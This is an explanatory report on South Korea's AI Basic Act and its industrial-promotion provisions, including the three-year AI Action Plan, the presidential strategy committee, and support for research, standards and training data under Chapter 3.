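# Industrial promotion in South Korea's AI Basic Act and the goal of becoming a top-three AI power

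## The law, the ministry and the goal

The AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence, took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires or allows the state to build up the Korean AI industry, and it places duties on companies that develop or offer AI. The government presents the law as groundwork for the national goal of making Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, alongside the United States and China.

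The law's full title is the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust. English texts use both "framework act" and "basic act" for the Korean word *gibonbeop*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation under the law's full title in 2025, and its translator's note calls "basic act" the more literal term. Article 1 gives the law's purposes as protecting human rights and dignity, improving the quality of life and strengthening "national competitiveness", without mentioning a world ranking.

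### From nineteen bills to one Act

The government put a basic legal framework for AI on its agenda in December 2019, in its National AI Strategy. The fullest account of what followed is *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, by the Seoul law professor Sangchul Park (2026). The Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) gave the drafting to one of its agencies, the National Information Society Agency. Between 2020 and 2023, the ministry also convened four task forces, mainly of law-firm practitioners and scholars, to support the work. Lawmakers introduced the first bill in July 2020. Ten more followed in the 21st National Assembly, which sat until 2024, and a subcommittee approved a merged version in February 2023.

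That version expired when the Assembly's term ended. The obstacle was a clause declaring that the state would allow new AI first and regulate it later. The ministry wanted to keep the clause, but civic groups campaigned against it, and in August 2023 the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it. The next Assembly removed it.

Members of the 22nd National Assembly introduced nineteen new AI bills. The law firm Shin & Kim, in *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), counted five from the then ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two with sponsors from both sides. On 26 November 2024 the Assembly's science and ICT committee merged them into one bill, replacing the term "high-risk AI" with "high-impact AI". The Legislation and Judiciary Committee took up the bill on 17 December. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*, committee members still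 disagreed about the law's scope and about copyright in AI data, and the ministry replied that later legislation could deal with such points. The committee's chairman agreed and let the bill through.

The full Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*. The vote came during the crisis over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law and his impeachment, when the parties agreed on little else. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025 and had a year to prepare before it took effect. Korea was the second jurisdiction to enact a comprehensive AI law, after the European Union, but the first where one applied in full, because the EU is phasing in its law through 2027.

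Park attributes the pairing of industrial support and company duties in one statute to logrolling, the trading of support between groups that want different things. He thinks industry wanted the promotional articles, civic groups and progressive lawmakers wanted safeguards, and a single bill gave each side a reason to support the whole. He adds that ministry officials have informally implied that their main aim was a legal basis for promotion and that the regulatory articles were politically unavoidable. Informal remarks relayed by one scholar are weak evidence, and Park has his own ties to government AI policy. He advised the ministry in 2021 against copying the EU, and he has a role in a division of the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential body that approves the national AI plan. But the ministry itself, in a press release of 22 January 2026 that Park quotes, describes the Act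 as one that "focuses on industry promotion". 양 (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, an article from a Korean state research institute, similarly describes the Act as a mixture of a European model built on rights and an American one built on industry, with somewhat more weight on industry.

Some critics of combining promotion and regulation in one law support the promotional half. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) that the Strategy Committee should keep its power to set the national strategy and allocate resources but lose its power to dictate regulatory changes. Rules for medical or financial AI would then stay with the ministries that know those fields.

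The Assembly has kept the promise to pass the law first and amend it later. The official English text published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists two later acts that changed the law before it took effect. The second, Act No. 21311, is more relevant here and added provisions on public procurement, start-up funds and research institutes. The Assembly passed it on 30 December 2025, and the government promulgated it on 20 January 2026, two days before the AI Basic Act came into force. A further amendment, announced in October 2026, requires the sharing of training data built with state money.

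More changes are likely. On 6 November 2026 the Strategy Committee adopted a rule that all ministries must revise the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new AI laws. 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, reports an exception for defence and national security, which the Act does not cover and for which the committee wants separate legislation.

### What the Act contains

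The Act has six chapters and 43 numbered articles, plus three that the December 2025 amendment inserted (17-2, 22-2 and 22-3).

| Chapter | Articles | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–5 | Purpose, definitions, scope, relation to other laws |
| 2 | 6–12 | The master plan, the Strategy Committee, an AI policy centre, an AI safety institute |
| 3 | 13–26 | Research, standards, training data, adoption, small firms, start-ups, skilled people, clusters, test sites, data centres |
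| 4 | 27–36 | Ethics, certification, duties of AI companies |
| 5 | 37–41 | Funding, statistics, delegation, investigations |
| 6 | 42–43 | Penalties and fines |

The Act's promotion provisions are in three places. Chapter 2 sets up the planning, above all the master plan, a national AI plan that Article 6 requires every three years. Chapter 3 is the core and, with the inserted articles, by some way the longest chapter. Article 37, in Chapter 5, covers funding. The duties on companies begin only at Article 31, after the first four articles of Chapter 4, which deal with ethical principles, voluntary committees, trust-building policy and support for certification.

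Those duties depend on the kind of AI. High-impact AI means systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in ten listed areas, including energy, healthcare, hiring, lending, transport and school assessment, or in any area the government adds by decree. A company must check whether its system is high-impact and, if it is, manage the risks, prepare explanations of the system's results, protect users, keep humans in control and document all of it. Providers of high-impact or generative AI must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, and generated output must be labeled. Separate safety duties cover very large models. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, gives the threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations of training (a count of arithmetic steps), and the model must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a broad and serious risk to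 fundamental rights. Large foreign providers must appoint a Korean representative; Kabar's *S. Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law* (2026), a reprint of a Yonhap news agency report, names OpenAI and Google as the two that currently qualify. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised to impose no fines for at least the first year. Unlike the EU's law, the Act doesn't ban any type of AI outright.

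### The decree, and the difference between "shall" and "may"

A Korean framework act sets out principles, creates bodies and names the policies the state should pursue in a field. Much of the detail comes later, in an Enforcement Decree that the president issues without a vote in the Assembly, and in lower-ranking ministerial notices and guidelines. In a typical provision, Article 33 lets a company ask the ministry whether its system counts as high-impact and leaves the remaining procedural details to the decree. The ministry released its draft decree and guidelines on 17 September 2025. The final decree followed on 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect.

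Park's main complaint is that the ministry used the decree and guidelines to change whom the law protects. The Act requires companies to protect "users", and the ministry included businesses that deploy somebody else's AI in that group. In Park's view, this shifted duties that should have fallen on these businesses to the developers and distributors who supply them. Whether or not Park is right, the case shows how much the Assembly left open.

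The promotional articles also depend on the decree. The December 2025 amendment included provisions on start-up support, public-sector demand for AI and help with costs for people who cannot easily afford AI services. Digital Today reported that these provisions first needed changes to the decree, so they took effect six months after promulgation rather than with the rest of the Act on 22 January.

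Some of the act's provisions impose duties, which the government must carry out, while others grant powers, which it may lawfully leave unused. Article 6 imposes a duty on the science ministry, which "must create" a master plan every three years, as Asia Business Daily put it when the bill passed. The plan "must include" certain contents, from basic policy directions to the securing of funds, in the English wording of the Vietnamese law journal Pháp luật và Phát triển. Article 33 contains both a power and a duty. In the translation Park reproduces, the minister "may establish and disseminate guidelines" on what counts as high-impact AI, but "shall" answer a company that asks for a ruling.

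Summaries of the Act often blur the difference between what the government must do and what it may do. The minister must draw up a master plan, as Shin & Kim's note on the Korean text makes clear, but OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in a widely used policy database, says the minister "may establish and implement" it. Permissive wording is common for the support measures, however. Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed* describes the industrial part as a list of support that the government "can provide", from research assistance to help with adoption.

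A duty to write a plan can also be weak, because the minister need not include any particular sum of money or reach any target. Shin & Kim made roughly this point four days after the vote, when it wrote that the Act named the industrial policies the government should pursue but that their concrete content had yet to appear.

The government can carry out much of its AI policy without any duty or power under this Act. On the day the bill passed, then science minister Yoo Sang-im promised to promptly build a national AI computing infrastructure. The Act would not take effect for more than a year, so his promise could not have rested on it. Budgets and older laws already allowed the government to act, and they still do.

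### The ministry and its minister

The science ministry administers the Act. The ministry took its present form through reorganisations between 2008 and 2017, which joined a ministry for science policy to one for information and communication. The latter had begun as a postal agency and grown into the telecommunications regulator, and its side of the merged ministry was given AI policy. Park thinks this explains a lot, including the choice of one law for every sector. In his account, the regulator had already expanded from the post to telephone networks and then to internet platforms, saw AI as the next field, and competed with other ministries for it. He calls this bureaucratic rent-seeking, though he grants that the ministry also faced public pressure to legislate quickly. The motive is hard to prove, but the ministry does have both the job of growing the AI industry and the job of policing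 it.

The science minister has since also become a deputy prime minister, a rank the ministry regained after 17 years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Construction Begins on National AI Computing Center, Infrastructure Expansion Underway*.

Bae Kyung-hoon, the minister who brought the Act into force, is an AI specialist who previously headed LG AI Research, the AI arm of the LG Group, one of Korea's largest conglomerates. President Lee Jae-myung, who had made the top-three goal his first campaign pledge, nominated him in June 2025. On 25 June Bae told reporters that he felt a strong duty to reach the goal "within the next two to three years", according to Asia Business Daily's *Bae Kyunghoon, Minister of Science Nominee*. He took office on 17 July. In his inaugural speech, summarised in MLex's *New South Korea science minister vows prompt action to bolster AI capabilities* (2025), he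 repeated the goal and promised a national AI computing centre, a new supercomputer and quick work on the decrees under the Act. He was still minister in August 2026, when he responded to a ranking that put Korea third by warning against complacency.

Bae made his best-known statement about the law on 22 January 2026, the day it took effect. Business Today's *South Korea Enacts Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports him as saying that the law provides a "critical institutional foundation" for Korea's ambition to rank among the top three. Only the quoted phrase is Bae's wording, and the rest is the outlet's paraphrase. The article draws on Reuters and does not name the speech or document the quotation came from. The claim was certainly the ministry's official line, because the title of its press release that day, in Park's translation, called the Act "the Foundation for Becoming AI G3", where G3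 means the leading three.

Yoo, who served under the previous president, had already called the law an important milestone on the way to the top three when it passed in December 2024, according to a ministry release carried by Smart City Korea's *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024). The goal remained after the change of government, and in February 2026 it became the stated vision of the first master plan under the Act.

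"Institutional foundation" could mean only that the Act gives ministries a legal basis for programmes they want to run, which readers can check article by article. It could also mean that Korea's rank depends on the law. That is a much larger claim, and anyone making it has to account for everything the government was already doing without the Act.

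## The three-year master plan and the committee that approves it

The promotional half of the AI Basic Act begins with planning. The first master plan, called the AI Action Plan, runs from 2026 to 2028.

### How Article 6 works

The minister first asks the heads of the relevant central agencies and local governments for their opinions, and may also request documents from them and from public institutions. The minister then drafts the plan and submits it to the Strategy Committee for review and approval. Once the committee approves it, the minister must implement it. Amendments follow the same steps, although minor ones can skip them. *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), a summary of the original text on Vietnam's Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal, gives the fullest English account of this procedure.

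Article 6 makes the plan mandatory. Shin & Kim, writing in Korean, uses *surip-hayeoya* ("must establish"), and the firm also uses "must" in its English note. ITIF reads the article as a requirement too.

Article 6 also lists what the plan must contain:

- the basic directions and strategy of AI policy
- the training of specialists, and groundwork for developing and using AI
- laws, institutions and culture for a sound "AI society", including AI ethics
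- sources of funding and directions for investment
- fairness, transparency, accountability and safety
- the direction of the technology, and responses to changes in education, work, the economy and culture
- anything else the minister considers necessary to promote the industry and international cooperation

Article 17 adds to this list by requiring the government to reflect in the plan its efforts to bring small firms into the AI industry. The December 2025 amendment added the opening of public data for AI training, which does not appear by name in any of the original headings.

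### The Strategy Committee

The committee is older than the Act. President Yoon's government set up the National AI Committee in 2024 under a presidential decree. A later president could replace that decree without the Assembly's approval, and Lee Jae-myung did so three months after taking office. Shin & Kim noted at the time that he had promised in his campaign to strengthen the committee and lead AI policy himself. Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Decree No. 35735 establishing National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee* dates the new decree to 4 September 2025 and notes that it repealed the old one.

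This left the Act out of date before it took effect in January 2026. Article 7 still named the National AI Committee, according to the original Act's contents list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025), but the president had already replaced that body. The December 2025 amendment wrote the new committee into the law, so a president can no longer abolish it by decree alone. The amended contents list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) gives the committee's official English name in Article 7 as the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy.

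The president chairs the committee. Its other members are ministers, the officials responsible for AI in the presidential office and the National Security Office, and outside experts whom the president appoints. The Act originally allowed 45 members and one vice chair. According to Shin & Kim, the September 2025 decree increased this to 50 members and three vice chairs, and made the vice chair from outside government a full-time post. It also gave seats to the ministers for defence, health and welfare, the environment, labour, and small firms and start-ups.

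Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon has been one of the committee's vice chairs, according to DigitalToday. He has therefore helped lead the body that approves the master plan he must submit. This makes coordination easier but weakens the committee as a check on the ministry.

Under Article 8, the committee approves the master plan and changes to it, and reviews how ministries carry it out. It also decides on strategies for AI research and investment, the expansion of data centres, and the use of AI in manufacturing, services and the public sector. It finds and improves rules that hold the industry back. The 2025 decree added a long-term national vision, coordination of AI programmes between ministries, and checks on their results. MLex (2025) described the decree as a move from an industry-centred model to a broader strategy that also covers security and oversight across sectors.

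Article 9 deals with members' conflicts of interest, and Article 10 allows the committee to set up subcommittees, special committees and advisory groups. In September 2025 ITIF counted eight subcommittees:

- technology innovation and infrastructure
- data
- industrial applications and ecosystems
- public-sector applications
- science and talent
- society
- defence and security
- global cooperation

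They also help to review the government's AI budget, which was 10.1 trillion won for 2026.

### An AI Policy Center on paper

Under Article 11, the science minister may designate an AI Policy Center to provide expert help in drafting the plan. The center would study how AI affects the economy, culture and daily life, forecast social change, research possible laws, and help develop and spread international norms.

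As of July 2026, the minister had yet to designate a centre. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a paper for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, cites this as one sign that preparations for the Act were insufficient. She writes that the Act "called for" the centre, but Article 11 only lets the minister designate one, so the minister has breached no duty. Still, the government wrote its first three-year plan without the body that the Assembly intended to supply the analysis.

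### How the AI Action Plan came about

The committee began work on the plan at its first meeting, on 8 September 2025, more than four months before the Act took effect. The finished document, available in full from Smart City Korea, includes a history of the drafting. Over three months, the eight subcommittees and six task forces held about a hundred meetings and an overnight debate. They discussed the text with a council of chief AI officers, the vice ministers responsible for AI in their ministries. A draft was ready in November. The committee presented it to the press on 15 December, briefed 330 institutions and associations on 30 December, and invited public comments.

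The government reported the plan to the Cabinet on 10 February 2026, and the committee approved the final version at its second plenary meeting later that month. MLex's *South Korea council adopts final action plan to foster AI-led transformation* (2026), which draws on an official statement, dates the meeting to Wednesday 25 February. DigitalToday's *South Korea finalises AI action plan to advance into global top three* dates it to the Tuesday. Wednesday is more likely, because MLex published its summary late that morning, Korean time.

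The AI Action Plan counts as the first master plan under Article 6. Its subtitle is the Korean term for the statutory plan, with the years 2026–2028, and its cover names both the Strategy Committee and the science ministry. DigitalToday also calls it a statutory plan under the Act. Under Article 6, the minister draws up a plan and the committee then judges it, but the committee led the work on this plan from the start and later approved the result. The next plan should cover 2029 to 2031, so the minister needs to have it ready around the end of 2028, or by late February 2029 if the three years run from the date of approval.

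### What the plan contains

The plan has three pillars, which contain 12 strategic areas, 99 tasks and 326 recommendations. Each recommendation names a ministry, and most set a deadline.

| Pillar | Strategic areas | Examples of aims |
|---|---|---|
| An ecosystem for AI innovation | The "AI highway" (computing, data, networks and security), next-generation AI, skilled people, AI models, regulatory reform | First place in physical AI by 2030; a world-class Korean general-purpose model |
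| AI throughout the economy and the state | Industry, public services, regions, culture, defence | First place in manufacturing by 2030; one AI-based platform for citizens' requests to the state |
| Contribution to a global "AI basic society" | The AI basic society, global AI initiatives | Welfare that reaches people who have not applied for it; an AI hub for the Asia-Pacific region |

Physical AI means AI that acts in the physical world, mainly in robots and vehicles. The plan treats it as Korea's best chance of leading, because the country is strong in manufacturing and robot hardware and can't match American or Chinese spending. The related goals are to rank among the top three countries in humanoid robots by 2028 and to raise Korea's share of the world market for system semiconductors (chips that process data rather than store it) from about 3% to at least 10% by 2030. The plan also calls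 for at least 50,000 advanced GPUs by the end of 2028.

Some of these goals are much easier to check than others. Analysts can look up market share, but the recommendation on physical AI doesn't include a ranking or measure for deciding whether Korea is first, so the government could later choose one that suits it.

Much of the plan requires ministries to write other plans. The science ministry had until the end of March 2026 to produce a comprehensive plan for physical AI and a "K-Moonshot" strategy for AI in science, and until the end of June for a comprehensive plan for data centres. The industry ministry had to write plans for humanoid robots and for chip design by the end of March. Other recommendations require more than a plan, such as a national institute for AI in science by March and a national superintelligence institute by the end of 2026. The superintelligence institute is meant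 to help put Korea in the top three in AI technology by 2030.

The science ministry is responsible for 121 of the 326 recommendations, well ahead of education with 32, industry with 31, the interior with 25 and defence with 23. The committee gave itself nine. The deadlines are tight:

| Deadline | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | 81 | 24.8% |
| April–December 2026 | 185 | 56.7% |
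| 2027 or later | 60 | 18.4% |

More than four-fifths of the three-year plan's tasks were due in its first year, and ministries had about five weeks between final approval and the first deadlines. They had known the draft since late 2025, so many had presumably started work. But the schedule suits a government that wants quick results more than it suits a three-year planning cycle, and it leaves little for 2027 and 2028 unless the committee adds tasks.

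The plan covers industry in far more detail than trust, although Article 6 requires it to cover both. None of the 12 areas has ethics, fairness or transparency in its title, though individual tasks touch on these subjects. For example, the National Intelligence Service has until mid-2027 to build a system in which security firms and white-hat hackers test public-sector AI for safety and privacy problems.

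### Where the plan goes beyond the Act

Defence is one of the plan's 12 areas, although the Act does not apply to AI for defence or national security. The plan aims to cut the time for acquiring military AI well below the ten years or more that traditional weapons take. For this part of the plan, the ministries have to rely on other laws and their ordinary powers.

Training data is a clearer example of how the government can use several kinds of authority for the same policy. The science ministry had until the end of June 2026 to propose a law requiring data from state-funded projects to go onto AI Hub, the government's site for training data, unless the data were sensitive or proprietary. A legal duty to share came with the October 2026 amendment. Under the plan, the budget ministry also had to change its spending guidelines so that the rule would apply to all projects from 2027, even before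 the law was in place. The government could achieve much the same result through these guidelines as through a statute, although a later government could reverse them more easily.

The plan asked the interior ministry to set higher quality standards for public data by March 2026, so that companies could use the data for training and for AI services. It also called for a single national platform where users could find public and private data. Korea already had around 200 data platforms and a site that linked them. According to the plan, the site had poor standardisation and outdated entries, and many data holders had neither a duty to connect to it nor a budget to do so.

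### Changing other laws

Under Article 20, the government "shall endeavor", in the Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal's wording, to improve laws that hinder the AI industry, both to develop the industry and to build trust. The article names no law to change and sets no deadline, so it would be hard to show that the government had broken this duty to make an effort.

The Action Plan's area on regulatory reform is more specific and includes copyright, which the Assembly had put off when it passed the Act. The government would help AI developers and rights holders trade where a market for licences exists. If there is no such market, it would help rights holders refuse the use of their works for training, and developers could use works that carry no refusal notice and pay for them later. The plan also proposes legal changes to let developers train on personal data without removing the identifying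 details. The government could have proposed all of this without Article 20, because Korean governments can introduce bills on any subject.

The science ministry has opened a formal channel for industry, academics and civil society to discuss changes to the AI Basic Act, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*.

Article 8 is stronger than Article 20 because it involves a second party. The Strategy Committee may recommend that a ministry change a law or system, and the ministry must then draw up a plan to do so, as ITIF explains. The duty covers the plan, but the Assembly still has to pass any new statute the change requires.

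### The November 2026 legislative framework

The committee considered AI lawmaking as a whole at its third plenary meeting, on 6 November 2026. About 60 people attended, according to 박 (2026) in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*. Ha Jung-woo, the full-time vice chair, ran the meeting in place of the president.

The members faced a clear risk that ministries and lawmakers would write overlapping or contradictory rules. In the 29 months after the current Assembly opened in 2024, its members and the government introduced 477 bills that mentioned AI. The total for the previous Assembly's four years was 170, so the monthly rate had risen almost fivefold, though many of these bills may mention AI only in passing.

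The committee's answer, the Korea AI Legislative Framework, sorts AI laws into four fields: developing AI, spreading its use, ensuring safety and trust, and preventing misuse. Its main rule is that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law, or change a decree, before they propose a new statute. Besides the exception for defence and national security, 김 reports two others:

- For data centres and other fields where industry needs legislation quickly, a separate law remains possible.
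- If misuse of AI becomes a real danger to life, health or basic rights and existing laws can't deal with it, the government will legislate fast.

The framework favours clarifying existing rules for companies over giving them new duties. The committee plans to help ministries apply the framework and to check whether they do. It has no such oversight of Assembly members, who can introduce AI bills regardless of the framework.

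The same meeting created seven task forces for problems that cut across ministries or that existing bodies can't handle well. One must find ten tasks by June 2027 to prepare the Action Plan for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. So the government expects to revise its plan about halfway through the three years. Adding ten tasks would be more than a minor change, so Article 6 would require the minister to consult again and the committee to approve the revision. Other task forces will work on cyber resilience, training data, and combinations of Korean models and Korean chips. Ha said that the committee, now in its second year, had to go beyond its plans and produce results that people and companies could feel.

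### Is the committee too powerful?

ITIF wants to remove the committee's power over regulation. It thinks Article 8 creates a "de facto master regulator", a single body that can tell every ministry which rules to change. Because such a committee knows less about each field than the ministry in charge, ITIF expects its rules to be too rigid for safe products and too weak for dangerous ones.

ITIF supports central planning because it keeps ministries from scattering money and skilled people across unconnected projects. The Action Plan provides some evidence for this view. It found that several ministries ran separate semiconductor policies, and that four bodies oversaw data policy or settled data disputes, which confused the people who had to apply the rules. No single ministry could easily fix that, because each controls only part of the system. Bae has made the same case, calling the committee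 a "national AI control tower", DigitalToday reported.

The argument for coordination also applies, at least in part, to regulation. Lee warns that a patchwork of AI rules would create duplication and loopholes, and wants new rules to fit with Korea's existing laws. But she also wants the science ministry to work with specialist ministries to define high-impact AI, since a mistake by a traffic-light system has very different consequences from one by a newsroom tool. Her two recommendations are compatible if a central body keeps the rules consistent and the specialists decide what they contain.

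So far, the committee has stayed fairly close to that division. Under the November framework, ministries that want to change the law look first to the AI Basic Act, but medical rules stay in medical law and financial rules in financial law. ITIF's concern is still reasonable, because a future committee could use the same power to go further, and putting the AI Basic Act first gives the science ministry, which administers it, more influence over other ministries' AI rules.

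However, ITIF's proposed amendment might change less than the think tank hopes. The president chairs the committee and appoints the ministers, so he can press them to change their rules with or without Article 8. The article probably matters more for agencies with some independence from the president, such as the Personal Information Protection Commission, which also has tasks under the Action Plan.

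## Support for research, training data and skilled people

The AI Action Plan sets tasks and deadlines for ministries, and Chapter 3 of the AI Basic Act provides a legal basis for much of the spending. The chapter starts with research, technical standards and training data, and later covers skilled people and research institutes.

ITIF sharply criticizes the Act's regulatory half but wants the state to take an active role in supporting research, training data and skilled people. It gives the standard economic argument that markets underinvest in things whose benefits spill over to others. A company that pays for a shared dataset or trains an engineer may end up helping its rivals, so it does less of both than the country needs.

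The original Act mixes duties and powers in this field:

| Article | What the state must do | What the state may do |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (research) | None | Fund research, cooperation and commercialisation |
| 14 (standards) | Strengthen cooperation with international standards bodies | Write, revise and spread standards; support private work on them |
| 15 (training data) | Adopt policies to expand the supply and use of data; run a single platform | Pay for datasets; charge fees |
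| 21 (skilled people) | Train AI specialists in Korea | Attract specialists from abroad |

### Research under Article 13

Article 13 lets the government fund projects it expects will help the AI industry develop. These include tracking technology trends abroad, cooperation, and turning research into products. The article also covers research on safety functions, privacy protection, assessments of AI's effects on society, and other safeguards for rights and dignity.

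The article covers more than software because Article 2, in CSET's translation, defines AI technology as "hardware, software, or application technologies necessary for AI implementation". Research on chips or robots can therefore qualify, which suits a government that wants to lead the world in physical AI. ITIF criticises the Act's separate definition of an "AI system" because it could bring ordinary software under regulation, but accepts broad language in the parts that support an industry.

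The Enforcement Decree sets the criteria for choosing projects. In the September 2025 draft, the science ministry proposed that projects should fit national AI policy, help to build and use training data, support industrial growth and jobs, bring economic benefits, and be practical and technically feasible. Most competent applicants could make a case on every point, so the criteria leave officials a lot of discretion.

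### Does the Act fix research priorities?

ITIF objects to Article 13 because it writes research priorities into a statute. The think tank argues that by naming ethics and safety topics, the article "effectively predetermines" what state-backed research should focus on. In its view, money could go to work that isn't the most urgent or promising for Korea, and the list could become outdated as the technology changes. ITIF wants the Assembly to delete the priorities and let the science ministry write and update a national research roadmap instead. The ministry already manages state research under the National R&D Innovation Act of 2020, so ITIF sees no need for a second law to direct it.

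ITIF reasonably worries about outdated lists, but it overstates what Article 13 does. ITIF itself writes that the article "empowers" the government to fund projects, so a minister could spend nothing on privacy research without breaching it. The list also includes commercialisation and other work unrelated to ethics, and the article's official title, as given in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's contents list (KLRI, 2026), covers both "development and safe use".

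Other parts of the Act give the government further flexibility. Article 19 lets it prioritize research that combines AI with particular industries. The minister can also revise the master plan between its three-year editions, which already makes it fairly close to the flexible roadmap ITIF asks for.

The government has also not treated Article 13 as a restriction. Its first master plan includes a superintelligence institute, a programme for AI in science and plans for humanoid robots and chips. According to ITIF, the draft decree's criteria mainly concern industry and the economy, and none mentions ethics or safety.

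Naming a topic in a statute probably gives it a small advantage in budget negotiations. An official who wants money for privacy research can cite Article 13, while one with a new idea for training models has to rely on more general wording. People who care about safety research have more reason to complain about the article than ITIF does, since the government may leave every safety topic on the list unfunded. That research has a more secure place in the AI Safety Institute, which analyses risks and develops evaluation methods under Article 12.

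### Technical standards

A technical standard is an agreed specification, such as a method for testing a model or a format for marking AI-generated images so that other software can recognise them. Article 14 lets the government create, revise and spread such standards and support private bodies that do the same. Shin & Kim describes Articles 13 and 14 as state support for building the industry's foundations.

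ITIF approves of the Act's support for private standards and its duty to cooperate internationally, but it doesn't want officials to write standards. It expects government-written standards to lag behind industry practice and be little used abroad. ITIF thinks the government should bring companies together and help them take part in international bodies.

The Act requires labels on AI-generated content. A purely Korean format would be much less useful to companies that sell abroad, even if it worked well at home, because they need labels that foreign platforms can read. ITIF would drop the labelling duty and have the government promote voluntary standards such as that of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Under such standards, files carry secure data about their origin and editing history, whether a person or an AI made them.

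Still, Article 14 does not require the government to write any standard. ITIF asks only that the decree clarify Article 14, but it wants the Assembly to amend Article 13. A state standard also makes sense in some cases, such as for the format of the government's own datasets.

### Training data and the AI Hub

Training data are the text, images, recordings and other material that a model learns from. The December 2025 amendment added a definition of the term to the Act, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

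Article 15 imposes firmer duties than Article 13. The science ministry must pursue policies to increase the production, collection and use of training data. It must also run what ITIF translates as an "Integrated Provision System", a single platform for managing and offering datasets. The draft decree required the platform to keep the data organised and traceable, check its quality, connect to other systems and let users search all the datasets together. Article 15 also allows funding for new datasets but does not require it.

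ITIF writes that the platform should be available for "free use" by the private sector, but the Act also lets the government collect fees. These are consistent if "free" means open to everyone rather than without charge. The draft decree would let the ministry set different rates for different types and uses of data, but require it to exempt public, non-profit and educational users. Companies would therefore pay most of the fees, including the small ones that have the most trouble collecting their own data. A ministerial ordinance would contain the full rules.

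The Act gave a legal basis for offering data, which the ministry had already been doing for years. The ministry has run the AI Hub since 2018 to supply universities and small firms with data they would struggle to obtain themselves. At the end of 2025 the hub offered 945 datasets from state projects, plus others from Korean laboratories, companies and institutions, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부사업으로 만든 AI 데이터 개방 확대…국무회의 통과* (2026).

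### The October 2026 amendment

The October 2026 amendment will require anyone who builds or generates AI training data in a state project to connect that data to the AI Hub or supply it. Until now, the hub has had no general legal claim on data that other state projects produce.

The Cabinet passed the amendment on 13 October 2026, together with a change to the Data Industry Act. *'AI 데이터의 확보·제공 확대' AI기본법·데이터산업법 개정안 통과* (연, 2026) reports that both should take effect in April 2027, six months after promulgation. The Korean Cabinet considers government bills before they go to the Assembly, and also considers laws the Assembly has passed before the president promulgates them. Taking effect in April requires promulgation in October, so the Assembly must have passed both changes before the Cabinet did.

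Despite this duty, those who carry out a project may withhold data if they judge that sharing it would endanger trade secrets or national security, or infringe privacy or copyright. The Enforcement Decree will define the exact grounds.

These exceptions could greatly weaken the duty, because the people who would rather keep the data also decide, at least at first, whether an exception applies. A company has a motive to call its dataset a trade secret, since competitors could use it once it was on the hub. Many collections of photographs or recordings also contain faces, voices or copyrighted works. A good decree would require project teams to justify a refusal and to share whatever remains after they remove the sensitive parts.

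The amendment allows the science minister and the heads of other ministries to provide administrative, financial and technical support to those who supply data. They must also take steps to maintain the data's quality, which matters because a duty to hand over data is easy to meet with a badly labelled dataset.

The master plan requires the budget ministry's spending guidelines to impose the sharing rule from 2027. If they do, project teams will have to follow it about three months before the law obliges them to share anything.

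### One portal for finding data

The change to the Data Industry Act concerns One-Window, a portal that opened in 2025 and shows users which platform has the data they need. It complements the AI Hub, which supplies the data itself.

The science minister may ask public institutions and private organisations to provide information about where they keep data. Public institutions must comply unless they have a special reason not to, but private organisations may refuse. The minister may also give technical and financial help with the connection.

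By August 2026, One-Window had linked 88 platforms, 73 of them public and 15 private, including the government's public data portal and a platform for financial data. The master plan counted about 200 data platforms in Korea, so more than half were probably still not linked. The new law requires public bodies to connect and may fund the work. It can offer private platforms only funding, and they may have commercial reasons to stay out.

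### Personal data and other legal gaps

Some of the most important rules on training data are outside the AI Basic Act. On 20 August 2026 the Assembly amended the Personal Information Protection Act to let developers use lawfully collected personal information for AI development under special conditions. Newspim's *AI 개발에 개인정보 활용 길 열렸다…개보법 개정안 국회 통과* (2026) indicates that this exception is for cases where pseudonymised or anonymous data alone aren't enough. The master plan had proposed a similar change. For a company with years of customer records, the exception could matter more than a few hundred extra datasets on the AI Hub.

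On 26 June 2026, Lee Hoon-ki of the Democratic Party and nine other lawmakers introduced a bill to state in the AI Basic Act that developers may use non-personal data to build and train AI. They argue that privacy law leaves a gap because it doesn't directly govern such data. On 7 August, the bill was one of nine pending amendments to the Act that lawmakers had introduced since 22 June, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*.

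The proposal is broader than it sounds because non-personal data include many copyrighted books, articles and pictures. A general statement that developers may use such data would raise the copyright question that the Assembly put off when it passed the Act in 2024. Unless lawmakers explain how the principle fits with copyright law, companies might gain less certainty than the bill's sponsors hope.

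### AI research institutes

The December 2025 amendment added two articles on research bodies. With the science minister's permission, Article 22-2 allows universities, companies and others to found institutes for research on developing and using AI. The aim is to secure innovative AI technology.

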